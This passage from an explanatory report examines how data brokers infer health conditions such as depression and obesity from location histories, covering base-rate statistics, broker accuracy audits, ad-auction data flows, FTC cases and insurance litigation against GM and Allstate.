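| People with the condition | 80 | 400 |
| Labelled correctly | 60 | 300 |
| Labelled wrongly | 230 | 150 |
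| Missed | 20 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 60 of 290 (21%) | 300 of 450 (67%) |

A label is equally strong evidence of obesity and of depression. For each condition, the model flags 75% of people who have it and 25% of people who don't, so a label triples the odds that a person has it. The odds of obesity start at 400 to 600, and a label raises them to 2 to 1. Depression is rarer, with starting odds of 80 to 920, so even after a label raises them to 240 to 920, the label is probably false.

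A sensitivity and specificity of 75% would be very good for a model that detects depression. If the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to an AUC of about 0.83, close to what Müller and colleagues found among 57 students. In their national sample, the AUC was 0.57, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 55%. That model would label 458 of the 1,000 people as depressed, and 44 of those labeled, just under 10%, would have depression. Among people picked at random, about 8% would.

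Real base rates vary widely. According to SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, 15.1% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year. Terhorst and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.4% for depressive disorders worldwide. Official US figures in Tsai's *NCHS Releases Updates to Obesity Estimates* show that 40.3% of adults were obese and another 31.7% were overweight from August 2021 to August 2023. The last column below applies the same imaginary model to each rate.

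| Label | Base rate | Labels that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight or obese, US adults | 72.0% | 89% |
| Obese, US adults | 40.3% | 67% |
| Major depressive episode in the past year, US ages 12 to 17 | 15.1% | 35% |
| In recovery or recovered from a drug or alcohol problem, US adults | About 8.5% | 22% |
| Depressive disorder, worldwide | 4.4% | 12% |
| Treated for drug or alcohol use in the past year, US ages 12 and over | 2.6% | 7% |

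The share of people who are depressed at any one time is lower than the yearly figure. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) counts anyone who had at least two weeks of symptoms during the previous 12 months, including people who have since recovered. A label meant to describe someone's mood this week would therefore be wrong more often than the table suggests.

A high hit rate can mean very little, as the first row shows. A company could label every American adult "overweight", in the broad sense that includes obesity, and be right 72% of the time without collecting any data.

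### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false labels but misses more people who have the condition. The next table shows the size of both effects, using the same bell curves and the same 1,000 people, 80 of whom have depression.

| Threshold | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76 | 567 | 4 | 12% |
| Middle | 60 | 230 | 20 | 21% |
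| High | 31 | 46 | 49 | 40% |
| Very high | 13 | 9 | 67 | 59% |

A clinic that offers a free questionnaire to everyone it flags might choose the low threshold, since a healthy person who is falsely labeled loses a few minutes. Someone deciding whom to hire would need a far higher threshold. But even at the highest threshold in the table, 9 of the 22 labels are false.

Companies that sell lists have a reason to set the threshold low, because longer lists bring in more money. In The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*, the former advertising executive Arielle Garcia describes seeing one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. Scott McKinley, whose company checks brokers' data, says brokers have an incentive to hit "scale targets" and so put people in more categories than are accurate.

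### Why an advertiser can profit from a bad label

Advertisers care about how much more often a label is right than a random pick would be. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, estimated that 1,000 views of a banner advertisement cost $1.67 without targeting and $4.20 with it, including data, software and agency fees. For video, the figures were $11.98 and $18.90. Applying these prices to the two illustrative cases gives the cost of showing an advertisement to one person who has the condition:

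| | Depression | Obesity |
|---|---|---|
| Banner, shown to anyone | 2.1 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Banner, shown to people with the label | 2.0 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Video, shown to anyone | 15.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Video, shown to people with the label | 9.1 cents | 2.8 cents |

The depression label is wrong 79% of the time, yet it pays for itself with both kinds of advertisement. The obesity label is wrong 33% of the time, but using it makes banners more expensive, because so many people are obese that an advertiser can find them without the label.

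Showing a banner ad to the wrong person costs the advertiser less than half a cent. An employer that used the depression label to reject applicants would turn away 230 people in every 1,000 for an illness they don't have. An insurer might still profit from charging all 290 labelled people more, since the group would probably cost more to insure, but most of them would be paying extra for an illness they don't have. Jordan Abbott, the chief privacy officer of the data broker Acxiom, told The Record that the company's inferences are "informed guesses" and that errors worry him more in health and financial decisions than in advertising.

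### Audits of commercial profiles

Radway and colleagues report that users rated 48.8% of their app's results accurate, and contrast this with 24.4% for major data brokers on gender and age. The broker figure comes from Neumann and colleagues, who tested only one label. In late 2016, they took web browsers that 11 brokers had marked as belonging to men aged 25 to 54 and checked the label against what the users had told a survey panel. The label was right 24.4% of the time on average, and individual brokers ranged from 12.3% to 42.4%. The brokers worked from browsing records rather than location.

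Men of that age make up about 26.5% of internet users, so random picks would have done slightly better. This comparison may be slightly unfair to the brokers, because in most cases the researchers could check only ages 25 to 44, a smaller group than the 26.5% covers. The comparison with PRIVA-SEE is even less exact, because PRIVA-SEE could choose its five most promising guesses on any subject.

For other segments, the brokers' labels ranged from worse than random picks to nearly twice as good:

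| Segment | Labels that were right | Share of the population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.3% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |

Fitness is the closest of these to health, and its ratio is probably too high. The researchers counted people as interested in fitness if they said so in a survey, but the 48% is the share of Australians who exercise enough to benefit their health, and many people are interested in fitness but don't exercise.

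Newer evidence is patchy. Neumann told The Record that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than eight years earlier. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that advertising platforms don't publish estimates of their accuracy and that outside audits have produced conflicting results. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a researcher obtained personal data from 22 brokers. Some inferences gave several age ranges or contradictory interests, and two brokers wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or Spanish-speaking.

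No published audit appears to have compared a health segment built from location histories with the health of the people in it. The nearest evidence concerns weight and comes from web forms. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026) bought 396 records of people who had asked for health-insurance quotes. One seller, QuoteWizard, supplied heights and weights although its form never asked for them. About 80% of its records gave the same values, 65 inches and 175 pounds. Another seller, Aged Lead Store, listed all 200 people in its records as 69 inches tall and 170 pounds.

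These placeholders amount to health labels, because anyone who used them to calculate BMI would get 29.1 or 25.1 and class all 200 of Aged Lead Store's customers as overweight. The researchers also bought back the record of a customer they had invented, who was 70 inches tall and weighed 165 pounds, a healthy BMI of 23.7. QuoteWizard's record listed the usual 65 inches and 175 pounds, which made the customer overweight. The placeholders might still pass a simple accuracy check, because about 72% of Aged Lead Store's customers really are overweight or obese if they resemble other American adults. Vekaria and colleagues warn that such data could distort insurers' estimates of risk, though they didn't observe an insurer using it.

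Some advertising segments with medical names describe area averages rather than individuals. Gille, Meineck and Dachwitz report in *How data brokers are screening us* that The Weather Company said its segments for asthma, migraine and arthritis were based "solely on postal codes". The journalists also observe that brokers tend to play down their accuracy when discussing privacy and stress it when looking for customers.

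Accurate coordinates don't guarantee an accurate label, as in the case of Ruth, whose phone really was at the dialysis clinic. Augustine Fou, who studies advertising fraud, told The Record that location data is the exception to the industry's inaccuracy, and pointed to women whose visits to reproductive health clinics had come to light.

### Who is mislabelled more often

Researchers have measured unequal errors for a few groups, mostly with labels unrelated to health. For other groups, the argument that errors are unequal is based on how the software works.

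| Group | Likely error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who share devices | One person's traits attached to another | Measured for gender, from web browsing |
| Ethnic minorities, young people and residents of poor areas | Missing or wrong records | Measured for year of birth |
| Rural residents | Poor predictions of depression | Measured in one national study |
| Night workers | Workplace recorded as home | Reasoning |
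| Carers and health workers | A patient's illness attached to them | Reasoning |
| Disabled people | Barriers to going out mistaken for depression | Reasoning |
| People with few food shops nearby | Lack of choice mistaken for a preference | Reasoning |

Neumann and colleagues found that brokers' "male" labels were right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them, a gap they attribute to family members sharing devices. Household data also complicates health predictions. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) reports an AUC above 0.8 for predicting diabetes from purchases when the analysis covered only people living alone. Other participants had answered for everyone in their household, which made their data noisier. If Ruth lent her phone to her father for his appointments, his visits would appear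 in her location record even though she was at work.

The largest of these audits concerns gaps in coverage. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, sent the names and addresses of 35,720 North Carolina voters to the data broker Experian and bought each person's year of birth. They compared Experian's data with the voter register.

| | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
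|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Experian had the right age for only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26. Records were also worse in poor areas, but with poverty, age and gender held constant, being Hispanic still multiplied the odds of a missing or wrong record by 1.83. For a white man of average age in an average area, the same change in odds would raise the chance of such a record from 40% to about 55%, a smaller increase than the "83% higher risk" the paper describes. The audit tested a marketing service and included only registered voters, so it left out many of the people brokers are least likely to have on file.

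Neumann and Tucker, in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, likewise found that brokers profiled richer, better-educated and home-owning people more accurately. Absence from the data protects people from some false labels, but it can also harm them. In *Algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2023) uses that term for cases where bad or missing data prevents an algorithm from predicting successfully. According to Kaplan and colleagues, some people couldn't get a COVID-19 vaccine because the identity check relied on Experian's records.

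Research on depression has gaps too. Of the 19 studies that Terhorst and colleagues combined, eight recruited students and young adults and only two targeted older people. In location data, a retired person's ordinary week could look like a depressed student's.

No published study appears to have counted false health labels in the remaining groups, but the reasons to expect them are simple. If software records a night nurse's hospital as the nurse's home, every feature calculated from that home location will be wrong. Someone who uses a wheelchair may stay in because the nearest station has no lift. Someone without a car may eat at a burger restaurant because it is the only place within reach that sells a hot meal. In each case the coordinates are the same as they would be for someone the label fits.

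When a condition is less common in one group, a positive label is more often wrong in that group, even if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone. *Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults* (Emmerich, Fryar and colleagues, 2024) found that obesity was less common among Americans with a bachelor's degree. Suppose the rates were 30% for graduates and 45% for everyone else. With 75% sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the label "obese" would be right for 56% of the graduates who received it and 71% of the others. The company could raise the threshold for graduates until the two percentages matched, but it would then miss more obese graduates, and non-obese people without a degree would be more likely to be falsely labelled than non-obese graduates.

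### Whether greater accuracy would reduce the harm

If an employer rejects everyone with a label, greater accuracy reduces rejections most when the condition is rare. In the depression example, a perfect model would cut rejections from 290 to 80. In the obesity example, it would cut them only from 450 to 400, because 150 people would lose a false label but 100 whom the old model missed would gain a correct one.

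More accurate labels may not reduce the total burden of insurance prices at all. Suppose each of the 80 people with depression costs an insurer $3,000 a year more than other customers, and the insurer charges each member of a group that group's average extra cost.

| Extra charge per person | No labels | 75% model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people with depression, labelled | $240 | $621 | $3,000 |
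| 20 people with depression, missed | $240 | $85 | $3,000 |
| 230 people without it, labelled | $240 | $621 | $0 |
| 690 people without it, not labelled | $240 | $85 | $0 |

The insurer collects $240,000 in every column. The imperfect model overcharges 230 healthy people, and the perfect one puts the entire cost on people who are ill. Which is worse depends on whether one thinks people should pay for their own health risks, a question that can't be settled with better data.

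Accuracy is good when the label leads to something a person wants. A clinic with a perfect model would reach the 20 people it now misses and stop bothering the 230 who are well. But a correct label can also hurt people. The Record describes a cremation company that targeted advertisements at a Connecticut resident who had just finished chemotherapy.

Neumann and Tucker ask whether inaccuracy is a bigger concern than privacy for people on low incomes. The two concerns are hard to separate, because correcting errors usually takes more data. To remove Ruth's false label, a company would have to learn that she goes to the clinic with her father, perhaps by linking their phones or reading her calendar. It would then know more about both of them, and it would still correctly label her father as having kidney disease.

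## How location data and health labels are sold

The researchers in the earlier sections mostly asked people for their location histories. Commercial buyers usually get theirs through the advertising business, without any contact with the phone's owner. Suppose Ruth installs a free speedometer app:

1. She lets the app use her location, because a speedometer needs it.
2. Advertising software inside the app reads her location too.
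3. When the app has space for an advertisement, the software sends her coordinates and her phone's advertising identifier to an auction.
4. A data broker that takes part in the auction keeps a copy, whether or not it wins.
5. The broker combines all the records with the same identifier into a location history, and may link it to her name.
6. It finds the dialysis clinic in the history and adds her identifier to an audience segment, a list of people or devices under a shared label.
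7. An advertiser or some other customer buys the list.

There is evidence for every step between an app and a buyer, but it comes from different companies. Nobody appears to have traced one person's coordinates through the whole sequence.

### Advertising software inside apps

Android has no separate location permission for advertising software development kits (SDKs), so once a user lets an app read the phone's location, every SDK in the app can read it too. In *Developers*, an EFF investigation, Cohen and Budington (2026) reviewed the public instructions for dozens of widely used advertising SDKs. They highlighted four that collect location by default whenever the app has permission, so a developer who doesn't change the settings shares users' locations.

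| Advertising SDK | Reach the company has claimed | What developers are told about location |
|---|---|---|
| InMobi | Over 2 billion users | Sharing it "typically" brings in more revenue, and InMobi recommends it |
| BidMachine | Over 600 million users | Until EFF asked, one page stated that precise location was "not collected" |
| Verve HyBid | Over 1.5 billion users | Tracking is "enabled by default" |
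| Huawei Petal Ads | More than 85,000 apps | The off switch appears in the last section of a separate compliance guide |

BidMachine's statement was wrong. Cohen and Budington recorded the internet traffic from QR Scanner and GPS Speedometer, two apps that contain BidMachine's SDK, and found precise coordinates going to a BidMachine address. People have downloaded QR Scanner more than 50 million times and GPS Speedometer more than 10 million. Neither app showed a notice or asked for consent before it sent the coordinates, and on Google Play, neither listed location among the data it may share with third parties.

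BidMachine corrected its instructions but kept the default. It told EFF that it can get a location only if the user has given the app permission, and that app publishers are responsible for obtaining consent. But Ruth would have given permission so that the app could show her speed, and she may not know that the app contains another company's code.

Default location sharing doesn't always reveal a clinic visit. Verve replied that its SDK ignores GPS and blurs each location to a radius of at least 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). The SDK's public code supports this, because it uses the network's estimate of the phone's position and rounds the coordinates to two decimal places.

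The traffic test covered only two apps and one SDK. It shows that an advertising company received the coordinates, but not that a broker did.

### The auction and the broker

Many apps sell advertising space through real-time bidding, an automated auction for each space. The bid request can include the phone's advertising identifier, the time and, if the user has location sharing on, precise coordinates. According to EFF, the request may go to thousands of potential advertisers. All of those who receive it get the data, even though only one wins the space.

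The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, brought its first case over this kind of data against the broker Mobilewalla. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), the FTC alleged that Mobilewalla collected location data from auctions it hadn't won and kept the data indefinitely. The FTC's then-chair, Lina Khan, cited an estimate that these auction systems broadcast the average US internet user's activity 747 times a day. That figure includes web browsing, so it isn't a count of location broadcasts.

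Brokers also buy from one another, and some pay app developers to send them data directly. Gravy Analytics, which bought its data from other suppliers, claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones, according to the FTC's December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc.*

That is an average of 17 signals per phone per day, far fewer than in the depression studies, which recorded locations every few minutes. Evenly spaced signals would arrive about 85 minutes apart, so each of Ruth's mornings at the clinic would produce three, and her 25-minute lunch would probably produce none. Real signals are likely to come in bursts, when people use their apps, and some phones must send far more than others. A broker's record of one day may have large gaps, but Gravy offered at least three years of history, which at this rate would include about 1,400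 signals from the clinic.

The FTC also alleges that Gravy's coordinates could show which room a person was in, because they had at least five decimal places, equivalent to about a metre. The claim is overstated, because extra decimal places don't make a reading more accurate, but the coordinates could often identify the right building.

### From an identifier to a name

At this point the broker has an advertising identifier and a list of places. The FTC alleges that at least one of Gravy's suppliers advertised a service that connects identifiers to names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Gravy also encouraged businesses to match their own customer records to its database, and claimed to recognise 60% of customers when they did.

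A phone's movements can also identify its user. Venntel, a Gravy subsidiary that sells to government contractors and other public-sector customers, told potential clients that it had followed one device for 90 days and determined where its user slept and worked. If Ruth reset her advertising identifier, the new one would be easy to link to the old one because her phone would still spend every night at her address.

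Some brokers may save their customers the work of identifying a device's owner. Kochava, which settled with the FTC in May 2026, allegedly collected names, email addresses, ethnicity and yearly income along with advertising identifiers, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm WilmerHale (2023). HIPAA Journal reports that customers could get Kochava's location feed through public online marketplaces for a monthly fee, and that a sample was free.

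### Health segments built from visits

Gravy offered more than 1,100 audience segments and claimed to have placed over 250 million advertising identifiers in at least one of them. Its health-related segments included "Women's Health", "Elder Care Interest" and "Pharmacy Visitor during COVID Quarantine". Brokers also built custom lists, often by setting a virtual boundary, called a geofence, and identifying the phones inside it.

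| Broker | People on the list | How the broker found them | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravy Analytics | "New Parents/Expecting" | Attendance at events such as birthing classes and breastfeeding groups | Anyone buying from its catalogue |
| Gravy Analytics | People at breast cancer events | Geofences | One unnamed customer |
| Mobilewalla | Pregnant women | Several methods, including geofences around pregnancy centres | Unnamed clients |
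| X-Mode | Patients, presumably, around Columbus, Ohio | Visits to certain medical facilities and then to a pharmacy or infusion centre | A private clinical research company |

These are the FTC's allegations, but many of the ones about Gravy quote the company's own marketing and product documents. The FTC (2025) finalised an order against Gravy the month after the complaint.

X-Mode's rule seems more reliable than a single geofence, since a second stop at a pharmacy suggests that someone has a prescription. But a similar rule for dialysis would still mislabel Ruth if she collected her father's tablets on the way home. Gravy, whose segments included "Healthy Dads", had some much cruder rules. It told customers that people seen at toy shops and children's events could be labelled "Stay-at-Home Parents", but this rule would also cover parents who work all week and take their children out on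 Saturdays.

Gravy also sold a "persona" product, which let a customer supply one advertising identifier and get back every segment attached to it. The resulting file can inform a decision about one person, while a single segment, such as a list of people at breast cancer events, is useful mainly for reaching a group.

The FTC describes how brokers built some of their health segments. For those segments, the brokers relied on the places and events people visited, and did not use a pattern such as time at home to label someone depressed.

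### Depression and weight labels on sale

Data brokers sell lists of people with depression, though these lists apparently aren't based on phone locations. Kim (2023) contacted 37 brokers for the Duke University report *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans’ Mental Health Data*, identifying herself as a researcher and asking about mental health data. Of the 26 that responded, 11 were willing to sell it. One broker, which advertised names and postal addresses, directed her to lists called "Anxiety Sufferers" and "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States".

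The firms quoted very different prices:

| What the broker offered | Price |
|---|---|
| "Ailment Contacts" | $275 per 1,000 records, minimum order 5,000 |
| Mental health records from another firm | 20 cents each for 10,000, or 6 cents each for 435,780 |
| One year's licence | $20,000, later reduced to $15,000 |
| Counts of how often people in an area filled a prescription | $30,000 |
| The same firm's data with demographic details | Over $100,000 |

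The smallest order of "Ailment Contacts" would cost $1,375, although Kim's summary gives the price as $275 for all 5,000 records. It was often unclear whether a price covered data on named people or only aggregate totals.

The ten brokers that engaged most with Kim all asked what she wanted the data for, but she saw no sign that they checked her answers. Three asked for a sample of the letter she would send. One of them told her to rewrite her draft because it mentioned depression and anxiety. This restriction might spare people an upsetting letter, but it also keeps them from learning that they are on the list.

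One broker claimed that its "ailment predictions" were 77% to 85% accurate when compared with pharmaceutical data. Kim could not find out how brokers calculated such figures. If the broker meant overall accuracy, it could have scored higher by labelling nobody as depressed, because most people are not depressed.

Kim's report covers offers rather than completed sales. A Duke team later bought data on US military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. The team found health data, among other information, easy to obtain.

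The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) examines files that volunteers recruited by Consumer Reports requested from the broker Acxiom under new state privacy laws. Acxiom had made predictions about them in more than 3,000 categories, including their BMI percentile, their alcohol use and how likely they were to get a mammogram. The files also listed over 100 companies that had bought consumer data, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm and the drug company Janssen.

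According to The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), brokers infer people's health without access to their medical records and sell the inferences to insurers, healthcare firms and drug companies. Much of the data is wrong, and one file had six different guesses at a person's age. One woman's file included the coordinates of her home, but there is no indication that the broker Acxiom estimated anyone's weight from where their phone had been. A company's name in a file also doesn't show that the company bought the BMI estimate in it.

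### The leukaemia patient in San Diego

*Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, a KFF Health News report (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026), describes Chris McQueen, a San Diego resident who had finished leukaemia treatment a year and a half earlier. During oncology visits and monthly blood tests, McQueen's phone showed advertisements for juice cleanses, "natural" cancer treatments and clinics in Mexico that promised a full recovery with little chemotherapy. McQueen fears that other patients will try such treatments instead of following their oncologists' advice, and that this could kill them.

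The report's headline and subheading present the link between phone tracking and such advertisements as fact, but the evidence in McQueen's case is McQueen's own account. The report doesn't identify the companies behind the advertisements or the data they used. In the report, the explanation that brokers tracked patients' phones and sold conclusions about their health comes from McQueen and others who had complained on social media.

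They could be right, since brokers have sold lists of people who visited medical facilities. But someone with leukaemia may also search for the disease, read about treatments or join an online patients' group, and any of these could trigger the same advertisements. People also look at their phones in waiting rooms, so they would see some of these advertisements there even if advertisers weren't using their location.

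The timing alone can't show what caused the advertisements. An advertiser using a list of past visitors could reach McQueen anywhere, while one using the phone's current position would reach McQueen mainly at the clinic. Comparing the advertisements that appear at the clinic and elsewhere, with location access on and off, would give a better idea of the cause.

### The Gravy Analytics breach

Location data can also reach people who never paid for it. In early January 2025, hackers announced on the dark web that they had broken into Gravy Analytics. They posted several files as proof and threatened to release all of the company's location data unless it paid a ransom by 24 January (Sherman, 2025, *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*). Gravy confirmed the hack within days. The stolen data included tens of millions of phone coordinates, according to TechSpot.

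The files also revealed thousands of apps that may have been sources of the data. EFF reports that many of the apps' developers told journalists they had no relationship with Gravy or had never heard of it. They may well have been telling the truth, since Zach Edwards, a security analyst who spoke to 404 Media, concluded that the data came from advertising auctions rather than from a broker's code inside the apps.

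The FTC alleges that Venntel sold the name of the source app with each location, and the possible sources included pregnancy apps. An app's name can suggest a health label on its own, so a record from a pregnancy app could mark someone as pregnant even if her phone never left home.

According to MacRumors, the FTC's order required Gravy to delete its historic location data, but hackers had probably already broken in by then. Deleting the originals doesn't remove stolen copies, and anyone with the coordinates can look up which clinics they match.

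### The industry's case for targeting

Advertising trade groups argue that targeting saves people time, lowers the cost of finding products and pays for apps and websites that would otherwise charge for access, according to KFF Health News. Jim Potter of 4As Health, part of the American Association of Advertising Agencies, called advertising "a key part of the modern economy". He told KFF that a national privacy law should prevent "harmful or unexpected uses of data" but still let businesses provide "the services consumers request and expect".

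Targeted advertising helps pay for free apps, and some patients may welcome it. For example, the research company that bought X-Mode's list might have been looking for trial volunteers. But these benefits do little to justify brokers keeping data from auctions they lose, because a losing bidder pays the app nothing. Selling the location history of someone who only wanted a speedometer also seems to fail Potter's own test of what consumers expect. In a 2022 American Medical Association survey cited by Scaturro and Zenda, more than 92% of patients believed their health data should not be for sale.

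Brokers and advertisers also argue that location data is not sensitive in itself, according to Mario Trujillo, an EFF lawyer who disagrees. They have a point about single readings, since someone near a clinic could be waiting for a bus. Trujillo replies that collecting many locations reveals sensitive things, and brokers such as Gravy sold years of location data.

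## Effects on insurance, jobs and prices

Anyone who buys a health label can use it to decide what a person pays for insurance, whether they get a job or what price an app shows them. There appears to be no confirmed case of a label derived from a location history determining any of these outcomes. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies rarely tell people which data they used. In the closest documented parallel, General Motors sold records of people's driving to firms that rate drivers for insurers.

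### Which insurers can price by health

In the US, the Affordable Care Act (ACA) requires health insurers that sell to individuals and small firms to accept every applicant. They can vary the premium only by age, tobacco use, area and whether the plan covers a family. Such an insurer therefore can't lawfully charge Ruth more because she is labeled "kidney disease", whether or not the label is true. It might still use labels to choose who sees its advertisements, since healthy customers usually cost less to insure.

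Other insurers have much more freedom:

| Insurance | Can the insurer refuse someone or charge more because of ill health? |
|---|---|
| Health: ACA plans for individuals and small firms | No |
| Health: short-term plans | Usually, where the state permits these plans |
| Life | Yes |
| Disability, which replaces part of the income of someone who can't work | Yes, if bought individually |
| Long-term care, which pays for help with tasks such as washing | Yes |

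Applicants for life insurance usually answer medical questions, and the insurer checks the answers against prescription records and other files. Many life insurers use software that approves some applicants without a blood test, and a health label could become another input to that software. If Ruth's file wrongly listed "kidney disease", the insurer might send her for a blood test, which would show that her kidneys work. She would find "likely depressed" harder to disprove, because no blood test rules out depression and a clean medical record could mean that she never saw a doctor. If the insurer refused her, the refusal could count against her later, since insurers often ask applicants whether another insurer has turned them down.

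### Driving scores from General Motors cars

Many motor insurers offer discounts to drivers who let them record their driving. In a lawsuit against General Motors (GM), drivers say they never agreed to it. The US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia summarised their allegations in an April 2026 ruling, *In re: Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection*:

1. GM's OnStar system, which can call for help after a crash, also recorded where and how people drove. A feature called Smart Driver logged hard braking, speeds above 80 miles per hour and late-night driving.
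2. GM sold the records, with names and home addresses, to the data companies Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions.
3. Both companies calculated a driving score for each customer.
4. Insurers paid for access and used the information when someone asked for a quote.

The judge assumed these allegations were true to decide whether the case could continue, so the ruling doesn't prove them. Most of the claims survived, including those against LexisNexis and Verisk under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). The legal news service Law360 puts the proposed class at 16 million drivers.

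Driving scores and health labels both turn records of movement into judgements about risk, and they can be wrong for similar reasons. If late-night driving lowers the score, a nurse who commutes to night shifts will look like a worse driver than a colleague who works days.

California investigated the sales separately. In *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s Seat* (2026), the California Attorney General alleged that GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians between 2020 and 2024, and put GM's revenue from the two companies at about $20 million nationwide. GM had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data.

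The investigators found that GM's sale of driving data without drivers' knowledge had not raised Californians' premiums, probably because state law stops insurers from using such data to set rates. A similar limit on how data can be used could protect people from health labels that are already on sale.

It is less clear how many drivers in other states paid more. The California Attorney General's office stated these increases as fact in its press release, citing New York Times reporting, but wrote in its legal complaint only that they appeared to have happened.

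GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, less than two-thirds of its reported revenue from the sales, but the penalty covers only California. The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) records no admission of liability. It also requires GM to delete old driving data, with exceptions that include product research and defending lawsuits.

An FTC order that became final in January 2026 bans GM for five years from disclosing drivers' location and behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, which supply reports on individuals for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as emergencies.

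Texas also sued GM in 2024, alleging that it pressured drivers to enrol by warning that they would otherwise lose safety features, according to Insurance Journal's *General Motors Settles With FTC Over Sharing Driver Data* (2025). Nebraska's attorney general made similar claims about undisclosed sales in *State of Nebraska ex rel. Michael T. Hilgers v. General Motors LLC*.

### Driving scores from phone apps

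The case against the insurer Allstate is more similar to inferring health from phone location data, because the data allegedly came from ordinary phone apps. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described the claims in a March 2026 ruling, *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*. Thirty-nine motor insurance customers allege that Allstate and its subsidiary Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to include Arity's tracking software. One of the apps, Fuel Rewards, asked for people's location to help them find cheap petrol.

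The software allegedly collected location, speed and phone use, along with names and advertising identifiers. The customers claim that Allstate used the data to set premiums and decide whom to insure, and that it sold the data to other insurers.

They also allege that the software couldn't reliably tell whether the phone's owner was driving. If Ruth took a bus whose driver braked hard, the braking could go on her record. This would be the same kind of mistake as wrongly labeling her a kidney patient, since in both cases the software has the phone's position right but attributes someone else's driving or illness to her.

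Allstate and Arity argued that the customers had not shown that anyone disclosed or used their own data, and that the customers had agreed to the apps' terms. The judge found the claims plausible enough to continue and left most of the dispute about consent for later. According to *Allstate Driving Data Privacy Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, a law firm that represents customers, the judge dismissed three of the 38 counts. The companies answered the remaining counts in April 2026, and the court had not yet set a trial date.

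According to EFF, Texas brought its own case, alleging that Allstate and its subsidiaries secretly collected "trillions of miles" of driving data. A trial judge dismissed it because the companies lacked enough connection to the state (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow*, 2025). Appeal judges seemed divided when they heard arguments in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court*, 2026).

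The Illinois ruling would also matter to someone with a false health label. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumer reporting agencies give insurers reports for underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price) without the person's permission. The judge therefore blocked state-law claims that Arity needed customers' consent to pass on their information, but allowed claims about a lack of notice to proceed.

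Second, courts generally treat an insurance rate as reasonable once a regulator has approved it. The judge applied this principle, called the filed rate doctrine, to claims under the laws of more than a dozen states. Customers can't use those claims to recover an overcharge, even if they prove that a false label caused it, but they can still seek fixed sums where a statute provides them.

### Colorado's and New York's rules on outside data

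A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside data, or models built on it, to discriminate unfairly on grounds such as race, sex or disability. Outside data explicitly includes people's locations, purchases and social media habits. Regulators first applied the law to life insurers, who must document and test their models, and extended the rules to motor and health insurance in 2025.

The law doesn't ban insurers from using location data. Broadly, an insurer breaks the law if its model leads to worse outcomes for a protected group and the gap is larger than the group's insurance costs justify. For example, if disabled customers cost 10% more to insure, charging them 30% more based on a model would likely break the law, but charging them 10% more probably wouldn't.

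New York's insurance regulator goes further in asking insurers to explain their decisions to customers. Its 2024 circular letter on artificial intelligence and outside data also tells insurers to check whether a model disproportionately affects protected groups and, if so, to look for a less discriminatory alternative. An insurer that refuses someone or charges them more should disclose the reasons and the source of the information, even if a supplier keeps its model secret. Under this guidance, Ruth should learn that the insurer thinks she has kidney disease, and she could then tell it about her father.

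### Is it fair to charge people by risk?

Insurers defend individual pricing with the principle of actuarial fairness, which holds that people should pay premiums that match their expected claims. The FTC accepts part of this argument in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), where it treats insurance as a product whose price has to reflect each customer's risk.

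Insurers also warn that charging everyone the same price can drive away low-risk customers. Suppose 900 people each cost an insurer $200 a year and 100 people each cost $1,100. A single price that covers the claims would be $290. If 300 of the low-risk people find this too expensive and leave, the price for everyone else rises to about $329, which may persuade more of them to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. It is a serious problem for voluntary insurance such as life cover, because people who know they are ill have more reason to buy it.

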